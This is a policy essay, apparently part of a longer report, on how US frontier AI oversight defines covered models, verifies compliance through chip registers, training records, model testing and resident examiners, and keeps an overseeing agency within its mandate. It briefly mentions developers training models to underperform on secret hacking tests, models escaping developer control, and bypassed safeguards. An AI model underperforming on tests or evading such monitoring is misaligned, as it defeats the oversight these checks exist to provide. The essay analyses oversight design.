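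The Trump administration's voluntary accord of September 2026 also applies to companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, covering hacking, biological and chemical dangers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they each agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Companies join by signing, so nobody had to define a covered model or set a threshold, but a company that doesn't sign has no obligations under the accord.

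### A secret test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order, has no compute threshold. The text in the Federal Register gave the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

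Developers can ask whether a model they are still building would qualify. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

As written, this rule is very narrow. It names one capability, measures it directly and provides only for voluntary access. Coverage depends on how well a model hacks rather than how large it is, so a small distilled model could be covered when a huge one is not.

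Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X that handing over a model is voluntary but developers have no say in whether the NSA labels it. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his objection that companies can neither see nor contest the test that determines the label.

The order's statement that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing also limits the government less than it seems to. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order anyway, without an existing or new statute to support it. Officials also soon restricted models by other means. Besides the export order against Anthropic, they asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group on 26 June, then cleared a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

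Both restrictions came before the deadline for the order's test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold, though officials later cited an assessment by CAISI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A narrow definition of a covered model did not limit officials, because they could act without using it.

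### The definition reported in August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The next day, officials reviewed it with companies. Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing people briefed on those meetings, that a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and be closed, meaning that its developer has not published the parameters.

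| | Executive order, June 2026 | Framework as reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Advanced hacking | National security risks, with no clear definition |
| Level | A score on a classified test | State of the art, with no clear definition |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt |
| Access inside the company | Not specified | Limited during the 30-day review |

The reported definition is wider for a company with closed models. "National security risks" could include biological design, automated AI research or mass persuasion, none of which the order's test measures. "State of the art" is relative to the frontier, so some model always qualifies. The 2026 biosecurity policy similarly replaced named pathogens with a general description.

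For everyone else, the definition is narrower. A model has to meet all three conditions, and people briefed on the framework expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. But the new wording may change little if the NSA's classified threshold still determines what counts as a national security risk. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the text. A decision to cover a model with unremarkable hacking scores would be clear evidence that the mandate is widening.

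The limits on access are a less obvious extension. During the review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, let only some employees use it and log who did. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they would also restrict how a company uses its own unreleased model, including for AI research. The order mentions only giving the government access.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open-weight models. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for these models. A developer can't withdraw the parameters once people have downloaded them. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release models openly, since they could then avoid the review.

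There is a case for the exemption if open-weight models stay several months behind closed ones, because tests of closed models would then warn officials about what people will soon be able to download. A voluntary American programme also has little influence over Chinese developers. The exemption may have had a commercial motive too. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that companies learned of the exemption on the same day that a senior official promoted American open models abroad.

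### What secrecy hides

Little more of the framework had become public by the autumn. In September, a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, produced 132 pages of government records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unanswered. Test results may also be getting scarcer. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

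A custodian has good reason to keep the tasks in a hacking test secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and they might teach someone how to attack a real network. These reasons don't apply to the threshold. The custodian could publish the threshold and what the test covers, just as school examiners publish the pass mark and the syllabus but keep the questions secret.

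The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to notice mistakes. It proposes using government-funded research centres with security clearances as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, and the government would still make the final decision.

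The NSA also wants the models for its own work. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that this could mean using them as a customer, running them on government computers or testing them. His remark shows why the agency might like a broad definition of a covered model, since developers may hand over covered models a month early, but it doesn't show that the agency has stretched the definition.

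### When every new model passes the test

A capability threshold can go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold. OpenAI's newest models broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A law covering any model that could solve Zero Energy might soon include every frontier model, and the test could no longer show which was the most dangerous.

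This drift is easier to defend than the drift of a compute threshold. More models are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each year because companies can afford more computation, whether or not the models are dangerous, whereas more models pass a hacking test because more of them can hack. If they all can, a custodian with a mandate over hacking has a legitimate reason to inspect them all. The threshold should rise only if models at that level have become less dangerous, for example because networks like those in the test have become harder to attack.

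The institute treats its result as a minimum estimate of what the two models can do. A threshold based on such tests should therefore be somewhat below the level that would be dangerous. The mandate will then cover some harmless models, which is tolerable if the consequence is another test but much less so if it is a ban on release.

A drafter could combine the measures by attaching a different duty to each. Developers would notify the custodian of any model, open-weight or closed, trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the custodian would test it. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, that is about 15 models a year. Those that reached a published score on a hacking test would need a licence, and the same score would apply to smaller models that someone had shown to be dangerous. Companies that spend above a set amount on AI development would report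 how they use models internally. Specialised biological models would remain under a separate entry based on their training data.

To apply the relative threshold, the custodian would need to know the size of the largest training run, whether or not it had been announced. Developers would have to report their training compute in confidence, and the custodian would need some way to check the figures.

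## Checking compliance without inspecting every training run

A custodian has to check the training compute that developers report and also find out whether anyone is building a listed capability without reporting it. One forbidden model proves that somebody broke the rules, but to show that everyone obeyed them, the custodian must learn something about every training run that could have produced such a model.

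For most runs, the custodian only needs to know how much compute was used. Suppose a dangerous level of hacking skill takes at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Once the custodian knows that a run used less, it can ignore that run without seeing the data or the model. For larger runs, it has to check whether a run took place, how large it was, and what the model learned. Each of the main tools can be used to check only some of these things.

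| Tool | Did a run take place? | How large was it? | What did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Shows only where one could | Gives an upper limit | No |
| Saved training records | Yes, on registered chips | Yes | Indirectly, from the data |
| Tests of the finished model | Shows only that a model exists | No | Yes, for the skills tested |
| Examiners inside the company | Yes, at that company | Yes | Yes, if they can run tests |

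### Registers of chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements. Seven of them include a register of where AI chips are. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

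Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, although Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

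Satellite images can reliably identify a data centre that draws 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could check known sites well but would have more trouble finding unknown ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

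The weakness matters less for a mandate limited to the frontier. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for more than nine months. The largest runs therefore need sites that satellites can see. Satellites and registers would be of little use for checking compliance with a mandate that covered small biological models, which is another reason to rely on DNA screening there.

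A custodian can also use a register to calculate the largest run a site could have done. At the same speed, a site with 1,000 chips can perform at most about 10²⁴ operations in a month. If the operator can show that half the chips were serving customers, the limit falls by half. But the register doesn't show what the chips were doing, so the custodian still needs evidence from the runs themselves.

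### Checking the records of a run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get that evidence. (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind.) The scheme has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about the training run to prove that it produced those parameters.
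3. The custodian tracks the supply of chips, so that nobody can gather a large number outside the scheme.

An inspector can check the developer's records by repeating a short stretch of the training and comparing the result with the saved parameters. If they match, the inspector has good evidence of what the chips were doing at that point.

With snapshots, an inspector can sample chips instead of inspecting every run. Suppose a forbidden run occupies 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, and the inspector retrieves snapshots from 50 random chips. The chance that none of the 50 took part in the run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. To have the same chance of finding a run on 100 chips, the inspector would need to check about 525 chips. Sampling therefore requires the fewest checks for large runs, which matter most to a frontier mandate.

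Genuine records show how large a run was and what data went into it, but they give only indirect evidence of what the model learned. An inspector could search them for the genomes of human viruses, or for the hacking tasks Moonshot found in its own training data. But most hacking skill seems to come from ordinary programming material, and no search would reveal a skill learned that way.

Shavit's scheme is a design that breaks the task into narrower technical problems engineers would have to solve, such as how a developer can prove that a particular run produced a particular set of parameters. It does not cover consumer computers, so it would not restrict what people do at home.

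Later proposals combine several kinds of evidence so that the system still works if one of them fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) divides verification into two tasks. For computing that a country has declared, inspectors confirm that the models and test results are what the country claims. To detect undeclared computing, they confirm that every known data centre is accounted for and look for hidden ones.

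Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Some use external devices to monitor chips, which avoids having to trust the chip's own software. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If three independent methods each caught 60 percent of violations, together they would catch about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³). The combined rate would be lower if the same circumstances defeated several methods. Nobody has measured how often each method would succeed.

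### Testing the finished model

Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of what it has learned. A custodian interested only in hacking could test each new frontier model for hacking ability without asking how the developer trained it. But testing covers only the models that someone has handed over, so it can't show that no others exist.

The inspector also has to know that the company is using the model that was tested. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file of parameters, can establish this, because changing even one parameter produces a different code. The custodian could record the fingerprint at the test and compare it months later with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. Any further training would change the fingerprint, so the custodian would have to decide how much training requires a new test.

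In the United States, tests of this kind currently give outsiders very little assurance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part. The tests may still be useful to officials, but another government, or a rival company deciding whether to hold back its own model, can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

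Testing also comes too late for automated AI research, since a company can start using a model for research before submitting it for testing. Somebody has to be inside the company to check that item on the list.

### Examiners inside the company

Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether frontier developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show why such access is useful, since nobody could have estimated from public information alone how much faster the company's models were improving.

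In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups objected that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. A company could withdraw its invitation to evaluators just when they found something serious. Amodei has since proposed making the arrangement compulsory. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his November outline would give evaluators "employee-like access" and require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally.

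*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would use federal examiners instead. A permanent team at each of the most advanced developers would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company builds a model. The proposal compares the examiners to the federal staff who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

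Bills and frameworks in Congress give the work to different people:

- The Frontier Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- Anthropic's own draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the department and report any imminent listed risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
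- Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).
- A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require independent audits before a covered model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Private evaluators may want to keep the company they test as a client, an incentive government examiners don't have. But they may also find it easier than the government to hire people who understand frontier training. A law could use both, with private teams doing most of the testing and a few officials repeating some of it.

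The usefulness of an audit depends on the standard it checks against. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its own safety plan even if the plan is poor. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The November proposal tries to supply the missing standard with published hazard levels, each with required safeguards.

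Placing resident examiners at frontier companies would take few staff because there are few such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so a team of ten at each would mean 50 to 100 examiners. They could check training runs, internal use and security at the same time, and could notice a worrying result before training finished. But they would see only the companies that host them, so a custodian would still need chip registers to learn whether another company belongs on the list.

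### A draft treaty with three compute limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt work on artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join. Its aim is much broader than that of a narrow mandate, but its text is detailed enough to estimate how much work different compute limits would create.

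New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The draft also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model trained before the treaty, because people can still use those models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would need none. The table applies these limits to new runs as large as those that produced some existing models.

| Size of new run (FLOP) | Treatment | Existing models of this size |
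|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight | Largest protein model of Maiwald and colleagues |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Permission and monitoring | O'Brien and colleagues' filtered chatbots, the smaller Evo 2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited unless exempted | The full Evo 2, GPT-4o |

The prohibition would cover a good deal of ordinary AI. MIRI's researchers estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A model like Evo 2 might qualify, but someone would have to apply for the exemption.

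The middle range would include much university research, some of it on safety. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models with about 2 × 10²² FLOP to test whether filtering removes dangerous biology knowledge. Under the draft, they would have had to submit all their code and data before each run. American and Chinese inspectors would then have had to approve the run in writing, on site, and either country's inspectors could have refused. The code could have used only techniques from an approved list.

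The number of runs in this range could be very large. According to the draft, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the more realistic speed used above, it takes about 18 days. Suppose one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, each as fast as an H100, were used only for runs of this size, in groups of 16. They would complete roughly 25,000 runs a year. If two inspectors spent a week on each run, the coalition would need about 1,100 inspectors.

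That is an illustration rather than a forecast, but a higher limit would cover far fewer models. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A custodian with a small staff could examine each of those closely, but it would have to run inspections for the draft's middle range as a mass licensing system.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to register these groups and would update the register every 90 days. Satellites reliably find only sites about 600 times that size, so enforcement would depend on sales records, owners' reports and informants.

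The draft restricts research as well as training, because better algorithms would undermine its compute limits. The restrictions cover research that would make the treaty harder to verify, even if it is otherwise harmless. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

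Counting computation to check compliance can widen a mandate even if its list of dangers stays the same. Once officials depend on the count, anything that makes it less informative becomes a threat to them, including a more efficient training method that a hospital could use. A custodian with a narrow mandate should replace its checks as they become outdated, and it shouldn't have the power to prohibit research to preserve them.

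MIRI's researchers defend the low limits by arguing that nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous system. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but treat computation as the available substitute. If one mistake could end humanity, checking thousands of harmless runs may be justified. The case for low limits is weaker for hacking, because a custodian can test a finished model and restrict its use. Other proposals set much higher limits. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include a prohibition, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

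### Confirming one fact without revealing the rest

Full access to a company's code and data exposes trade secrets and sometimes personal information. An ideal check would confirm one fact about a run and reveal nothing else. Shavit's scheme is designed to prove that a run followed the rules while keeping models, data and training settings confidential.

How feasible this is depends on which fact is being checked. The simplest to check is the amount of computation. A chip could count its operations and send the custodian a signed total, which would show the size of a run but not its purpose. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes hardware that reports computation both to whoever is responsible for it and directly to an international agency.

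A fact about the training data is harder to confirm. Suppose the rule prohibits training on listed viral genomes. The developer could run an agreed search program on its own data and give the inspector only the number of matches. The inspector would then need proof that the program searched the data used to train the model. Shavit's saved records could provide that proof, if someone can make such proofs work for frontier training runs.

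Checking what a model can do is harder still, because it requires a test. The inspector could load a secret hacking test onto a sealed computer at the company, and the company could load its model onto the same computer, which would release only the score. The company would not see the questions and the inspector would not see the model's parameters, but both would have to trust the computer. The inspector may also need to see how the model reached its score to judge whether the test was fair, and the score alone would not show this.

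None of these methods is ready to replace inspectors. MIRI's researchers say remote attestation, in which a chip proves to someone elsewhere what it is running, is in its early stages. Koopmanschap and Barten think external devices might be able to check chips that lack built-in security, but they leave open whether such devices would cover every case. MIRI's draft therefore relies on people and simple rules. Inspectors would look at data under supervision, a log would record what they opened, and they couldn't take storage devices out of the building.

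Under a narrow mandate, examiners could at first read records on the company's premises and report only whether a run met each condition in the law. The company would still have to trust them with its secrets, as banks trust their examiners, but the law could make disclosing them a crime. Better technology could later reduce what examiners need to see.

### When inspection becomes a licence

Hacking skill first appears in frontier models, and verification there requires notice of every large training run and inspection of the finished model. For AI research, it also requires inspection of how companies use their models internally. These checks don't require the custodian to approve a run beforehand or to hold the model. The argument for collapse is therefore right that inspection has to extend across the frontier, but wrong about licences and custody.

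Inspecting every large run differs from controlling it, as long as developers can start training without permission and the custodian can stop a run only after finding a listed danger. MIRI's draft gives inspectors control over runs above 10²² FLOP, because no such run may begin until they approve it. Requiring developers to report these runs, but not to wait for approval, would give the custodian much the same information.

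Inspection can also become a form of licensing if developers who refuse it can't deploy their models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, and couldn't deploy a model unless they complied. Some penalty is necessary, or companies could ignore the inspectors. But if officials can keep asking for more material, they can delay a release indefinitely without finding a danger. A fixed list of what they may request and a deadline for completing the inspection would prevent this.

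Anthropic's draft bill separates the two powers more clearly. Evaluators could inspect and report, but only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic would benefit from such a strict standard, and a judge might act too slowly in an emergency. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development directly when a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

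Even a law with these limits may not be enough if officials have other ways to punish a company, because a request for access can then work as an order. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government's pre-release reviews worked informally during the summer of 2026 because companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

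Verification technology can widen a mandate in the same way. With one added function, a chip that reports its operations could also stop working when it reaches a limit, and several proposals include such switches. In Aguirre's plan, the international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. A drafter who wants reporting without control should forbid the custodian to require chips that need its permission to keep running. Otherwise the change from reporting to control would be easy to miss, since it could arrive as a software update to chips companies had already installed.

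## Keeping the agency within its mandate

A custodian's mandate can widen for technical or institutional reasons. Technical widening happens when the custodian can't do its own job narrowly. It has to test every frontier model, for instance, because hacking skill comes with programming skill. Institutional widening happens when a narrow method would work but officials find new uses for their powers. A custodian with examiners inside every frontier company would hold training records, test results and customer lists, and could delay a product. This information and power would be useful for other jobs. For example, officials might use a right to test a chatbot for hacking skill to find out how it answers questions about the president.

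A drafter can respond to technical widening by changing the list of capabilities or accepting more inspection, but should respond to institutional widening with legal limits on the agency. The two are easy to confuse because officials who want more power usually argue that their job requires it. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a narrower method would still get the job done.

### Why powers find new uses

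Drafters can do more about a vague purpose clause than about the other causes of an expanding mandate. If officials may act "for national security", they decide case by case what that means, and it is very hard to show that a particular use of their powers falls outside it. Secrecy makes this worse, because the people who might object don't know how officials interpret the words.

Fear of blame also leads officials to do too much. An official may lose her job if she clears a model and someone uses it to shut down a hospital network. She is less likely to be blamed for blocking a harmless model, because the thousands of people who would have benefited never find out what they missed.

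Finally, information is easy to reuse. A government may need a new law and a team of inspectors to collect a company's records, but another department can then search them with little effort.

### Search warrants that delay notice

American police normally have to tell people promptly that their home has been searched. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set a national standard for warrants that let police delay this notice. VICE News quotes Mark Jaycox of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, as saying critics were assured that the power was for terrorism cases and that the law didn't need a clause restricting it to those cases.

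Congress later required the federal courts to publish yearly counts. The figures below come from five reports by the Administrative Office of the United States Courts: *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* for 2007, the reports for 2013 and 2016, *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*, and *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

| Year to September | New warrants requested | Extensions requested | Drug cases, share of new warrants | Requests denied |
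|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 271 | 72% | 0 |
| 2013 | 6,480 | 4,649 | 80% | 11 |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 6,050 | 77% | 35 |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 11,638 | 71% | 20 |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 9,328 | 72% | 77 |

There were 38 times as many requests in 2023 as in 2007, though 15 percent fewer than in 2020. Terrorism accounted for 7 requests in 2007, or about 1 percent of the total. It accounted for 51 in 2013 and 71 in 2016, about half a percent of the total in each year.

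Drug cases dominated these figures from the start, so they don't show a power drifting from terrorism to drugs. In a partial count for 2006, 90 of 116 requests were for drug cases and none were for terrorism. The law had never limited the power to terrorism. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* quotes a 2005 statement by Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, that the Act had only codified a practice courts already recognised, and that it helped against serious crime as well as terrorism. The assurances Jaycox describes were narrower than the power itself, but they gave judges no reason to refuse a warrant.

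The growth in the table is harder to interpret. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers* argues that the counts combine secret home searches with other warrants that don't give immediate notice. Investigators used to read emails with only a subpoena and put tracking devices on cars without a court order. They now need warrants for both, so some of the growth may reflect stronger privacy protection.

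When agents request a delayed-notice search warrant, the U.S. Code requires the judge to report the request, the decision, the length of the delay and the offence, but not whether the agents entered a house or read an email, so the reports can't show which power the agents used. An AI custodian's statistics should record which power it used each time.

The judges denied only 77 of 26,315 requests in 2023. Perhaps investigators make requests only when they have a good case, but a broad standard also gives judges few grounds for refusing.

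### How "relevant" came to mean nearly everything

Section 215 of the same Act let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the court interpreted this to let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations* notes that the court's order covered nearly all the call records of certain phone companies.

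The government's reasoning resembled the argument for collapse. It couldn't know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist, so it wanted all of them. The public learned of the programme only from a leak in June 2013. Until then the court had heard only from the government, so nobody had argued for a narrower meaning of "relevant".

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the programme the following January. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) concluded that the statute didn't authorise the programme and recommended ending it. According to Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program*, the board objected to the idea that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations". The law allowed records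 to be collected only for an investigation, but the NSA was collecting them to improve its general abilities. Two of the board's five members disagreed with the majority about the law.

The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. That undermines the claim that the job required so many records.

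In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the statute didn't authorise the programme. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, so Congress had to act to keep it. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June, banned bulk collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific term, such as a phone number. The widening had therefore been mostly institutional, since a narrower method was available and the NSA stopped using even that in 2019.

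The expiry date had not been enough on its own. Congress had renewed Section 215 several times while the bulk programme was running, and most of the public had no idea what Congress was renewing. The expiry date became useful only after the leak, when opponents could refuse to renew the section unless Congress changed it. The section on delayed notice had no expiry date, so its critics never got the same opportunity.

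### Councils and school catchment areas

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for secret surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. Councils could authorise their own officers to follow people if the purpose was to prevent or detect crime. In 2008 Poole Borough Council watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Other councils used the Act against litter and dog fouling.

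As with the American warrants, the law partly regulated what officials had already been doing without clear rules. But the councils' purpose clause placed almost no limit on how minor an offence could be, and the officials who wanted the surveillance worked for the same body as those who approved it. In 2010 a tribunal ruled that Poole's surveillance had been unlawful.

Parliament then changed both features. Since November 2012, a council has needed a magistrate's approval for this kind of surveillance, and can use it only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Littering does not qualify. The change came four years after the Poole case became public. It helped mainly because a magistrate could now compare each request with a definite limit.

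### Limits that held

Some powers shrink without a scandal as large as the one over telephone records. American law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and FBI agents can search them for information about Americans. In April 2024 Congress renewed the law for only two years and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve such searches beforehand. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) reported that these searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. The timing suggests that the rules helped, though a change in what the FBI counts as a search could also lower the figure.

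Other agencies have kept narrow mandates for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends improvements, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane, and its accident reports can't serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Because it has so few powers, other officials have little reason to borrow them. In the 1970s Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department, which it often has to criticise, and it now has its own budget. It investigates train, ship and pipeline accidents as well as plane crashes, but has never become a regulator.

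A custodian limited to notice and inspection could follow this model closely. A custodian that can refuse licences needs stronger limits, because other officials will want to use that power. The select-agent programme has such a power and has kept to its listed organisms. Officials review the list regularly and can shorten it.

### Export controls as a threat

The United States has no AI custodian yet, but its officials already use a custodian's powers without most of these limits. On 15 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met and adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure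 to take responsibility". Nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building the task force's incident-reporting system. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he said in an interview that the government would use export controls and other executive powers against companies that didn't cooperate. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he says the June order against Anthropic came within two hours of the company's refusal to withdraw a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Mondaq's *License To Model* adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

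The government has real security reasons to want to act quickly. Attackers can start using a bypass the day they find it, and a company may be slow to notice an incident or reluctant to admit that its safeguards failed. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. He wants the government to be able to verify what outside auditors find. He also opposes a broad slowdown, so the administration isn't openly seeking control of all frontier training.

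These are good reasons for emergency powers and independent tests, but they don't justify punishing a company for failing to "cooperate". A company could refuse to cooperate on something unrelated to a dangerous capability. The Pentagon, where Michael works, also buys AI models and has fought Anthropic over limits on their military use. The reports of the interview don't show that he meant to use export controls in that dispute, but no published rule would stop him from trying.

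The law behind the June order was also broad. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the Commerce Department relied partly on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Almost any frontier model fits that description, regardless of its score on a hacking test. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from controls on foreign nationals inside the United States because it worried about hurting business. That exemption was a policy choice, so the next administration could drop it without changing the law.

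The Cato Institute argues that officials can remove a model from the market without publishing criteria or reasons or giving the company a way to appeal. It sees a risk to free speech, because a president could use the same powers against a chatbot he considers "too woke". It points out that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and also plans to treat some ideological bias as a deceptive business practice. The two matters are separate, but one agency could pursue both against the same company.

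The June letter cited two legal provisions, and Legion Legaltech did sue, so Cato overstates its case when it says that no specific statute binds the executive and that companies can't turn to the courts. But the department soon withdrew the order, and Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled in late July, so officials can make the same threat again without having won in court. Cato's criticism of the missing criteria is stronger, because a company can't easily show that an order was unjustified if nobody has said what would justify one.

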